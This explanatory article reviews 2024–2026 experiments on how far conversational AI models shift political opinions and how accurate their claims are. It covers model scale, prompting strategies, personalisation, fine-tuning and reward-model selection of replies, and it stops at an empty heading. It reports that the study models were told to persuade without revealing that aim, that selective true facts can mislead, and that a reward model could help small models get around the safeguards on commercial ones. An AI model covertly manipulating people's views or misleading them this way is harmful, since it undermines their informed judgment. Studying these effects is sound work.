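# How AI persuasiveness scales, and what it costs in factual accuracy

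## How persuasion and accuracy are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much a conversation with one of these models shifts people's political opinions. Some have also checked whether the models' claims were true. Together, the two measurements help show whether persuasiveness grows faster than accuracy as models improve.

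Most of the evidence comes from one British project. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports three experiments on adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so 42,357 different people took part. The team then counted and rated 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

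### The models and their size

A language model goes through two stages of training. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gets good at predicting the next fragment of text. This stage uses trillions of fragments, called tokens. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, such as training it on example conversations or rewarding some replies over others.

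Researchers usually describe a model's size by its effective compute, the estimated number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used in pre-training. For the open models in the *Science* study, the figures match six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The smallest model in the study, from Alibaba's Qwen family, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The larger model took about 5,000 times as much computation, a little under four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the biggest commercial models extend the range further.

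The sizes of those commercial models are guesses, because their makers do not publish them. Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the values from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computation behind AI systems. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they relied on remarks from industry insiders that it used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. The uncertainty is considerable. One table in the manuscript lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while another in the supplement lists it at about 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times as much.

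A large model might persuade better than a small one because of its size or because of how its developer trained it afterwards (post-training). To separate these effects, the researchers gave ten open models the same generic post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, none about persuasion. Among these chat-tuned models, size varies while post-training stays fixed. The developer post-trained models, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, keep the post-training their makers gave them, which outsiders cannot see, so comparisons among them mix the effects of size and post-training.

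### From random assignment to percentage points

All three experiments followed the same procedure. Participants first wrote a few sentences on what they would change about the world, and an automatic check removed anyone whose answer was incoherent. The rest gave their age, education, party and other details. Software then drew one policy for each participant, such as allowing UK police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Participants rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100: how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second scale and averaged the three, so answers of 60, 30 and 65 became 60, 70 and 65, giving a score of 65.

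The first experiment then randomly assigned 75% of participants to talk with a model instructed to persuade them, 5% to read a static message of about 200 words written by GPT-4o, and 20% to a control group. For participants who talked with a model, it also randomized which model they got, which of eight persuasion strategies the model was told to use, and whether the model received the participant's own explanation of their view. Because these choices were random, if groups that differ in only one of them later hold different opinions, the difference must come from that choice or from chance, and chance accounts for little in samples this large.

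Each conversation lasted two to ten turns. Participants could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Afterwards, participants rated the same issue on the same three scales, explained any change in their own words, and learned the purpose of the study.

Most people in the control group also chatted with a language model, on subjects like dogs, office work or e-books, but in the first experiment about a fifth of them read a short non-political text instead. People asked the same question twice within 15 minutes sometimes change their answer, and some will change it after any pleasant conversation. The control group's answers shift in these ways too, so subtracting their average removes these shifts from the estimate.

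The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement after the conversation, in percentage points (pp). Suppose 1,000 people talk to a persuasive model about facial recognition and 1,000 others, the control group, talk to a model about dogs. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the control group 51, so the persuasive effect is 10 pp. The first group's 11-point rise overstates the effect because the control group also rose by one point. The researchers also adjust for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise.

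An effect of 10 pp is an average change in attitude, not the share of people who changed sides. The average would be the same if everybody moved ten points, or if a quarter of people moved forty points and the rest didn't move. A person who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy. The average also depends on who is included, since people who already agree have little room to move. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 pp for all participants and 15.2 pp for those who had disagreed at the start. Effects quoted here are for all participants unless stated otherwise.

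In the first experiment, a conversation with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.4 pp, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 7.9 to 8.9. Such estimates would be too high if the people who quit were the ones the model had annoyed. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a final rating, depending on the experiment, but the share reached 10.6% for the smallest Qwen model. When the researchers reran their analyses assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, the GPT-4o figure fell from 8.4 to 8.2 pp, and the main conclusions held.

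### Counting claims and checking them

Measuring accuracy involved half a million claims, too many to check by hand, so the researchers automated the work in two steps.

GPT-4o first extracted the fact-checkable claims from all 668,823 messages that the persuading models had sent. It was prompted to skip common knowledge and to write each claim so that it made sense on its own, including the country, the date and any source. The number of these claims in a conversation is its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), giving a short reason and links to its sources. The accuracy share is the proportion of claims that scored above 50, which was 81% across all models and conditions.

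The researchers calculate a model's accuracy share by finding the share of accurate claims in each conversation and averaging over conversations. If one conversation has two claims, both accurate, and another has twenty, twelve of them accurate, their shares are 100% and 60%. The average is 80%, although only 14 of the 22 claims, or 64%, were accurate. Conversations with no factual claims are excluded. The cutoff at 50 is coarse, because a claim rated 51 counts as much as one rated 99. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full 0–100 scores and got substantively the same results.

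To test a language model as a fact-checker, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and rate their accuracy, then compared the average of the two with the model's results. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The professionals' scores correlated somewhat less with each other, at 0.78 for the number of claims and 0.67 for accuracy, partly because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. The results still suggest that the automatic ratings are about as good as a single professional's.

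The check has limits, though. A correlation shows whether two raters put messages in the same order, but not whether their scores are at the same level. If one rater scored every message ten points lower than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly. The 81% could therefore be too high or too low without these figures showing it. All 198 messages also came from a single model, the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers chose them to spread evenly from no claims to ten and from wholly wrong to wholly right, and raters agree more easily on messages that differ that much than on a typical batch.

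Random errors in individual ratings have little effect on averages over thousands of claims, but errors that favour one condition would bias the comparison. For example, a model told to argue from evidence might cite more obscure statistics, and the search-based rater might give low marks to claims it cannot confirm. The evidence-heavy conversations would then look less accurate than they were. The validation does not rule this out, because it did not compare conversations under different persuasion strategies. Measured accuracy also varies between experiments for the same model. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, a gap far too large to be sampling error, so comparisons between models are safest within one experiment.

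Scoring accuracy claim by claim misses some ways of misleading people, even when every claim is checked correctly. A model arguing for high-speed rail could correctly cite three lines that opened on time and within budget while leaving out a dozen that opened late or over budget. Every claim would score near 100, but the listener would come away with a false picture. The strategy that stressed information called for this kind of selection, since it told models to lead with "the most compelling evidence". The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong date in an aside lowers it as much as a wrong figure central to the argument. It also misses conclusions that do not follow from their premises, as long as each premise is true. The accuracy share therefore measures how often a model stated falsehoods, but a conversation with a high share can still be badly misleading.

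Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, and argue that AI should be compared with whatever persuasion people would otherwise have met. That comparison is fair for judging social harm, but less useful for judging whether persuasiveness and accuracy improve at different rates, which depends on how the same models change as developers scale, prompt and train them.

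### How long the effects last

Nearly every figure for persuasive effect is based on opinions recorded a few minutes after a conversation. Two follow-ups measured opinions again later. The *Science* team recontacted participants from its first experiment after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had compared frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers. They recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated their issues a second time, five to ten months after the conversation.

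| What people met | Effect straight after (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | Time elapsed | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | one month | 36% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | one month | 42% |
| Static message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | one month | 50% |
| Conversation with newer AI models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5–10 months | 14% |
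| Conversation with human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5–10 months | 5% |

After five to ten months, the models' effect is small but distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, while the human persuaders' effect is not distinguishable from zero. These rows can't be read as a single decay curve because the two studies used different models, instructions and people, and the later follow-up, unlike the main experiments, was not preregistered. Both studies still suggest that most of the shift fades but some of it lasts for months.

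Immediately after the experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 pp more persuasive than the static message, but the one-month rows show that this lead then shrank by 2.8 pp, to almost nothing. The estimate for the static message is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 pp, so a modest lasting advantage for conversation remains possible. Still, the shrinking lead raises doubt about whether other gains last, such as those from a larger model or a better instruction. Nobody has tested this, because the *Science* follow-up covered only GPT-4o.

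### Participants who are paid to listen

The studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in online research for money. The *Science* study paid a fixed fee. The study of expert persuaders paid about £12 an hour, and its typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants had agreed to take part and had shown that they could write a coherent paragraph, whereas someone who opens a campaign's chatbot outside a study has made no such agreement and can close it after one line.

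The sample was not representative of the British population. The *Science* team weighted its results to match the census on age, sex and education, which did not substantively change them. It also cited earlier work in which effects among crowd workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys. Weighting cannot correct for differences in willingness to discuss politics with an AI, because the census does not record it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

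Participants may also guess which answer the researchers want and give it. The control group does not remove this bias, because its chat about dogs gives no hint of what the researchers want. According to the September 2026 follow-up, effects that persist for months are hard to explain by politeness or inattention. By that reasoning, the 14% of the effect that remained shows that some of the original shift was real, but it is unclear how much of the rest was.

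These limits are serious for estimating how many opinions a persuasive chatbot would change in an election. If only one in twenty of the people a campaign approached would sit through such a conversation, and the other nineteen were unmoved, an effect of 10 pp would come to 0.5 pp across everyone approached. The limits matter less for comparing two models, or two ways of instructing one model, because both groups come from the same pool of paid, patient participants. Even these comparisons might not hold outside the studies, since long replies full of facts may persuade people who are paid to read them, while others stop reading by the second message.

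## How persuasiveness changes with model size

Larger language models do better than smaller ones at most tasks, and by 2024 AI industry leaders were warning that the next models might also be much more persuasive. Nobody knew whether size had that effect, because testing it required many models of different sizes and thousands of people to read their messages. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) was the first test on that scale, and it used static messages.

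### The static-message experiment

The team tested 22 open models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each one the same light post-training on 10,000 general instructions and answers. They also tested two of the strongest commercial models of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, without further training. Each of the 24 models wrote three arguments of about 200 words for each of ten positions in American politics, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages.

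In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. About 75% read a message written by one of the models, 5% read an argument by a human author, and 20% read nothing and served as the control group. All participants then rated the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers then fitted a line through the results:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − m)

Here N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm, and m is the average of ln N over the 24 models. The slope of 1.26 means that the effect rises by 1.26 pp each time ln N rises by one, or each time a model becomes about 2.7 times larger. Doubling a model's size raises ln N by 0.69 and adds about 0.9 pp, while a tenfold increase raises ln N by 2.30 and adds about 2.9 pp. The slope's 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.87, and the corresponding interval for the gain from a tenfold increase is 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

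The 5.77 is the effect of a model of average size. The team gives that size as 37.9 billion parameters, which is the ordinary average of the 24 sizes. But a line fitted to logarithms has its midpoint at the average logarithm, which corresponds to about 6.2 billion parameters. The lower figure also makes more sense of the results. It gives the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent, an effect of about zero, whereas the higher figure would give it −2 pp. The slope is the same in both cases. With the midpoint at 6.2 billion, the line gives these values:

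| Parameters | Effect on the fitted line (pp) | Parameters added since the row above | Gain per extra billion parameters (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.5 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 9 billion | 0.32 |
| 100 billion | 9.3 | 90 billion | 0.032 |
| 1 trillion | 12.2 | 900 billion | 0.0032 |

Returns diminish with size because each step down the table adds the same 2.9 pp but takes ten times as many new parameters as the step before. The results form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic size axis, and a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens on one with an ordinary axis.

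Although the curve flattens, it has no maximum. On this formula, every tenfold increase in a model's size adds another 2.9 pp. The formula must fail eventually, since nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale. If persuasiveness were levelling off within the tested range, the points for the largest models would fall below the straight line. Hackenburg and colleagues tested for this by adding quadratic and cubic terms to the formula, and neither improved the fit. The test is weak for the largest models, because only two of the 24 had more than 72 billion parameters. The sizes of those two weren't public, so the team assumed 300 billion for both. It got similar results when it assumed a trillion or more.

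The researchers wrote that the best models of the time were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The fitted line supports this claim less firmly than the wording suggests. The 2.9 pp gain from a tenfold increase in size is small next to the cost of the larger model, but it is half of the average effect of 5.77 pp. The researchers also compared models directly and found that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The line predicts a gap of about 4.7 pp between models of those sizes. Both results can be right, because each of the smallest models had only about 350 readers, compared with roughly 2,400 for each commercial model. A difference of a few points can easily go undetected in a sample that small.

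The gains from size also varied between issues. The standard deviation of the slope across the ten issues was 0.87, which is large compared with the average slope of 1.26. On affirmative action, the messages had small effects and size made little difference, while on privatising veterans' healthcare both the effects and the gains from size were much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the proportional gains may be more similar across issues. For example, doubling a model might add 1 pp on an issue where opinions move easily and 0.5 pp where they don't, but the proportional gain could be the same.

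### The argument for a ceiling

The team expected persuasiveness to stop rising because of a second analysis of why the larger models persuaded better. The straight line alone did not suggest that it would.

The researchers measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and use of moral and emotional language. They also scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. For example, a message meant to argue for abolishing the electoral college would score 2 if it only explained, in legible English, how the system works. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set.

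Task completion was the only feature that reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less did not persuade at all, and persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher. Adjusting for this score, which compares models of different sizes as if they completed the task equally well, shrank the slope for size towards zero, and it was no longer statistically significant.

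If size helps only because larger models more reliably write a coherent argument for the assigned side, the gains should end once a model always does so. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores on this measure, so the team concluded that making models even larger would add little to the persuasiveness of static messages.

This argument has weaker support than the fitted line. Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan the analysis before they collected the data, and they could not assign size or task completion at random. Some third property of the models, such as better training data, could have raised both their task completion scores and their persuasiveness. The researchers acknowledge this and ask readers to hold the inference "lightly".

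The score is also coarse. A dull argument and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3 if they are legible, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. A perfect score therefore shows that a model meets these basic requirements, but not that it has no room to improve. The study's other measures were similarly crude, and none assessed the quality of the argument. If larger models write better arguments in ways that these measures miss, persuasiveness could keep rising after the score reaches its maximum.

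The adjustment can also hide a real effect of size. Task completion varied mostly because very small models wrote gibberish or went off topic. Among the models that completed the task nearly every time, completion scores hardly vary, so they can't explain the remaining differences in persuasiveness. Those differences may be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

The published version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, March 2025), makes more cautious claims than the preprint. It reports the same experiment, with 24 models and 25,982 people, but drops the phrase "log scaling law" from the title and abstract. It describes the best models as "only slightly" more persuasive than much smaller ones, where the preprint said "barely". It calls task completion a "potential mediator"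 of the best models' advantage and says further scaling "may not" add much to persuasiveness, where the preprint said it would not.

In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as the model gets larger, and developers trust such formulas enough to plan expensive training runs around them. The formula for persuasion is much less precise. The top of its confidence interval is almost three times the bottom, and the differences between issues are also large. It summarizes the 24 models well, but it is a poor basis for predicting how persuasive a new model will be.

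The preprint gives two other caveats, both related to what the team tested next. First, the team had not trained any model to be persuasive, so the highest effect it estimated, about 12 percentage points, might be higher with such training. Second, 200 words may be too few for a large model to show what it can do. Larger models might do better in conversation, where a model has to answer objections it could not have foreseen.

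### The conversation experiments

The later *Science* study tested this with the conversations between people and 19 models that the previous section describes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which carried out the study with several universities, put the question of whether model size is the main driver of persuasion first in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*

Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by effective compute rather than parameter count. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasive effect. The increase was 1.83 points among the chat-tuned models, which the team post-trained identically. Among the models post-trained by their developers, it was only 0.32 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

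The slope for chat-tuned models is the best available estimate of the effect of size alone. These models span about 3.7 orders of magnitude in compute, so the slope implies a difference of about 6.8 pp between the smallest and the largest. That is large compared with the study's average effect of 9.4 pp, but each doubling of compute corresponds to a gain of only about 0.55 pp.

The concern about very small models applies here too. Dropout was high among people who talked with the smallest Qwen model, which suggests that it could barely hold a conversation. Some of the 1.83 pp may therefore come from the step between a model that can't converse and one that can. If so, making an already competent model ten times larger would add less than 1.83 pp.

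The slope for the developer post-trained models, which include the largest models in the study, doesn't show whether persuasiveness has stopped rising at the frontier. A flat slope could mean that it has, or that size still matters but post-training hides its effect.

Differences in post-training can hide the effect of model size. Suppose that model B was trained with ten times as much compute as model A, and that size alone would make B 1.8 pp more persuasive. Suppose also that A's maker rewarded long, detailed answers during post-training while B's maker rewarded brief, balanced ones, and that this difference alone would make A 3 pp more persuasive. A would then be 1.2 pp more persuasive overall, and anyone who plotted the two models' persuasiveness against their size would conclude that larger models persuade less. Such differences might cancel out across a great many models, but only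 a few companies make frontier models, and each post-trains its models in its own way.

The sizes of these models are also only rough estimates. Random errors overstate the size of some small models and understate the size of some large ones, which makes the slope look flatter than it is. The result of 0.32 pp therefore doesn't settle whether size still matters among commercial models. It does show that an outsider can't use estimated compute to predict which of two commercial models will be more persuasive.

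### Why the two slopes differ

In the static-message study, persuasiveness rose by 2.9 pp with a tenfold increase in parameters. Among the chat-tuned models in the conversation study, it rose by 1.83 pp with a tenfold increase in compute. Because the increases are in different quantities, the smaller figure doesn't show that size matters less in conversation.

Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute rises tenfold, so the slope is the same per tenfold increase in parameters or compute. But developers usually train larger models on more text. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. A tenfold increase in compute then corresponds to only about 3.2 times as many parameters,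 and the static-message slope becomes 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute.

The conversation study lies between these two cases. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest Llama model, parameters increase about 810-fold and training tokens about sixfold. If the models in between follow the same pattern, 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute equals about 2.3 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, which is within the static-message study's interval of 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

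The two studies are consistent once their results are in the same units, though this doesn't show that size has the same effect in both settings. The first study used American participants and ten issues, while the conversation study used British participants and 707 issues. The open models in the first study were also a generation older. Its smallest model had 70 million parameters, a seventh as many as the smallest in the conversation study, so more of its size range consists of models that can barely write.

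The choice of measure may also matter because parameters and training tokens may affect persuasiveness differently. In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of training tokens predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters did. If parameters matter more than tokens, two models with the same compute could differ in persuasiveness because one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text. A slope per unit of compute averages over such differences.

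### The models of 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The newest results come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study comparing AI with debating champions and canvassers, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026. It used six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20.

The main text gives one combined figure for the six AI models, 13.9 percentage points in the first two of its four experiments, and shows their separate estimates only in a chart. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so the team chose it for the last experiment, on donations to charity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, gives a fuller ranking, with the two Claude models ahead of those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, but his ranking has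 the same model at the top as the paper's.

We can infer little about the effect of size from the ranking, because none of the four companies publishes the size of these models. Even the two from the same company, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, may differ in size, in post-training or in both. The six models also were not all tested on the same participants, because the experiment with canvassers used only three of them.

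The pooled figure is more useful because it allows a rough check on how much of the recent progress model size could explain. It is 5.5 pp above the 8.4 pp that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached in the *Science* study. At 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 5.5 pp would take about a thousand times the compute of GPT-4o. Even on the lower of the two estimates of GPT-4o's compute, that comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁸ operations, far more than any company is known to have used to train a model, so something other than size must account for most of the difference.

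Part of the difference comes from how the experiments were run. The 2026 study told every model to give people plenty of information, the instruction that earlier work had found most effective, whereas the 8.4 pp is an average over eight strategies. The 2026 study also covered only ten issues, and the debaters had voted on the positions they expected to argue best. Its six models included GPT-4o, so the 13.9 pp isn't a measure of newer models alone.

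Other differences between models could easily outweigh the effect of size, as one experiment in the 2026 study shows. The AI models normally replied with about 300 words almost at once. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the same models to about 50 words and the typing speed of a human debater, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp. At the chat-tuned slope, cutting a model's compute by a factor of about 200 would produce the same drop. A large model trained to answer briefly could therefore be less persuasive than a smaller model that writes at length.

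*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most persuasive of four commercial models, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in the middle and Grok 4 last. Anthropic sells Sonnet as a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, so the most persuasive model was not its company's largest. The ranking held across the study's issues, but the researchers did not randomly assign which side of an issue people heard argued, so differences between participants may explain some of the variation in effect size.

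### Tests without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some developers and researchers replace the human listener with a second language model. The first model generates arguments for a position, and the testers prompt the second for its opinion before and after it receives them. Such a test can cover dozens of models in an afternoon, which makes it an attractive way to study the effect of model size.

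Tests in which one model tries to persuade another are much weaker evidence than studies of people. They measure a change in the opinion a model writes down, which depends on how its developer trained it. A model that learned in post-training to agree with users will appear easy to persuade, whatever the quality of the argument. Very small persuaders may also do better than they would with people, since a model will read a rambling message to the end and a person might not. In the static-message preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that only changes in the attitudes of real people can measure persuasiveness reliably. Model-to-model tests may still be useful for screening, if researchers first check that they rank models in the same order as human participants do, but they can't establish how many percentage points a larger model gains.

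As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer experiment on people that varies model size while holding post-training fixed, so the controlled evidence stops at the largest Llama 3 model. Running one with frontier models would be difficult because it requires versions from before post-training, which companies rarely release for their largest models.

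## How prompting and post-training raise persuasiveness

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds less than 2 pp, other factors must explain much of the difference between persuasive and unpersuasive models. The *Science* experiments tested four ways to make a model more persuasive: different instructions, information about the listener, extra training on persuasive conversations, and a second model that picks the replies. They also included two releases of the same commercial model, which give an idea of how much a developer's ordinary post-training matters.

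### Eight ways to instruct a model

The prompt, or written instructions, gave the persuading model a position to argue for and one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The basic strategy was only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each came from research on persuasion, and the last described all of them and let the model use any or none.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Gain over the plain prompt, all experiments (pp) | Gain in the third experiment (pp) |
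|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | +1.16 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree | +0.04 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80 |
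| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.60 pp and the plain prompt by 8.34 pp, a difference of 2.26 pp (95% CI 1.84 to 2.75), or 27%. The free-choice prompt let models use any strategy but was less persuasive than the information prompt, so the models did not choose the most effective strategy on their own.

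The size of the gain depends on the model. In the first experiment's conversations on ten issues, which were mostly with open models, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt (+1.97 against +1.41 pp). The information prompt had its largest advantage in the third experiment, which used only commercial models. There, Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with the average of the other seven prompts. The persuasive effect was 10.4 pp instead of 8.5 for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, 11.8 instead of 9.0 for Grok-3, 15.4 instead of 11.8 for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, and 15.5 instead of 10.5 for GPT-4.5. The gain for the August 2024 GPT-4o is smaller than the overall 2.29 pp, while the other three are larger, partly because the seven other prompts include the ones that did worse than the plain prompt.

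The researchers say the extra benefit for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, compared with the older GPT-4o, is statistically significant. In their supplement, the third experiment's results support this for GPT-4.5, but the result for the newer GPT-4o just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The extra benefit for GPT-4.5 was similar in size in the second experiment, but far fewer people talked to it there, and the result could have been chance.

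Hackenburg and colleagues say their evidence covers only these strategies as AI models carry them out, so stories and moral appeals may still persuade when people use them. The models mostly used the strategy they were given, according to GPT-4o's grading of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for each one. But a language model has no personal experiences to share, and people may find it less empathetic than a human. Deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for conversations on the doorstep, may have a further handicap. The conversations averaged only seven turns, and a model that spends its first replies asking questions has fewer left for arguments.

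### Information about the listener

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, much of the worry about political persuasion has been about microtargeting, or fitting a message to what the sender knows about each person. The *Science* team tested three ways of doing this with a language model. In the first experiment, half of the prompts included the participant's starting score and their own explanation of their view. In the second, the team fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included a fuller profile covering details such as age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, the model that picked the replies also sometimes saw this profile.

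Personalisation added 0.43 pp across all methods (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5 pp effect without it. The eleven estimates range from −0.20 to +0.94 pp. The two largest came from open models in the second experiment, where a model that could see the profile chose their replies. The same method added only 0.35 pp to the commercial models in the third experiment.

Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different arguments. If the same argument for high-speed rail works best on nearly everybody, knowing that the listener is a 60-year-old Conservative doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalisation as evidence that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. The gain may also be small because a model without a profile still learns about the person from their replies. The experiment therefore measures the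 value of knowing these details in advance, and adapting to someone during a conversation could matter more.

Other work reports much larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That figure compares GPT-4, given a profile of the participant, with a human persuader who had none, so it reflects both the profile and the difference between GPT-4 and a person. It is also a change in odds, which can be large even when the average opinion moves only a few points.

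### Fine-tuning on successful conversations

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. In the second experiment, the researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-405B (405 billion), to persuade. Both had already received the generic conversation training.

In the simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the models to imitate replies from 9,270 highly persuasive conversations in the first experiment. This raised persuasiveness by an estimated 0.26 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so the gain was at most small and may have been zero.

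The researchers don't establish why imitation failed. One possible reason is that the model learned from many ordinary arguments. How far a person's opinion moves depends on the person as well as the arguments, so a set of conversations chosen for large shifts will include many in which ordinary arguments happened to reach people who were easy to persuade.

### A reward model that picks the reply

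The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked as follows:

1. Participants in the first experiment had 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and rated the issue before and after.
2. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
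4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This procedure doesn't change the persuading model's own parameters. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, which would change those parameters to favour persuasive replies.

The team tested each Llama model with and without the reward model, and with and without fine-tuning, for a total of four versions. The table shows the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points.

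| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic training only | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuned on successful conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Fine-tuned, with reward model | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across both models, the reward model increased persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points (confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Combining it with fine-tuning gave no detectable further gain.

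The study's abstract says that post-training boosted persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That figure matches the reward model's best case, in which the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. The same method improved the 405-billion-parameter model by 28% and commercial models by about 6%. AISI attributes the gains to "post-training on validated examples of persuasive conversations", which readers could easily take to mean the fine-tuning, but the reward model produced the gains.

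With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B matched the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 pp in the same experiment and took roughly 50 times as much compute to train, by the lower of the two estimates. It also did better than the plain Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 7.64 pp. The comparison with Llama-3.1-405B is cleaner because the two Llama models come from the same family, had the same generic training, and differ in compute by a known factor of about 50.

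Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could use such techniques to build highly persuasive systems and get around the safeguards on commercial models. Their experiment supports this only in part. The persuading model was small and open, but a reward model scored twelve candidate replies at every turn. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, using tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone avoiding commercial models altogether would need to train an open reward model, and the study did not test whether that would work as well.

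### Why the reward model helps commercial models less

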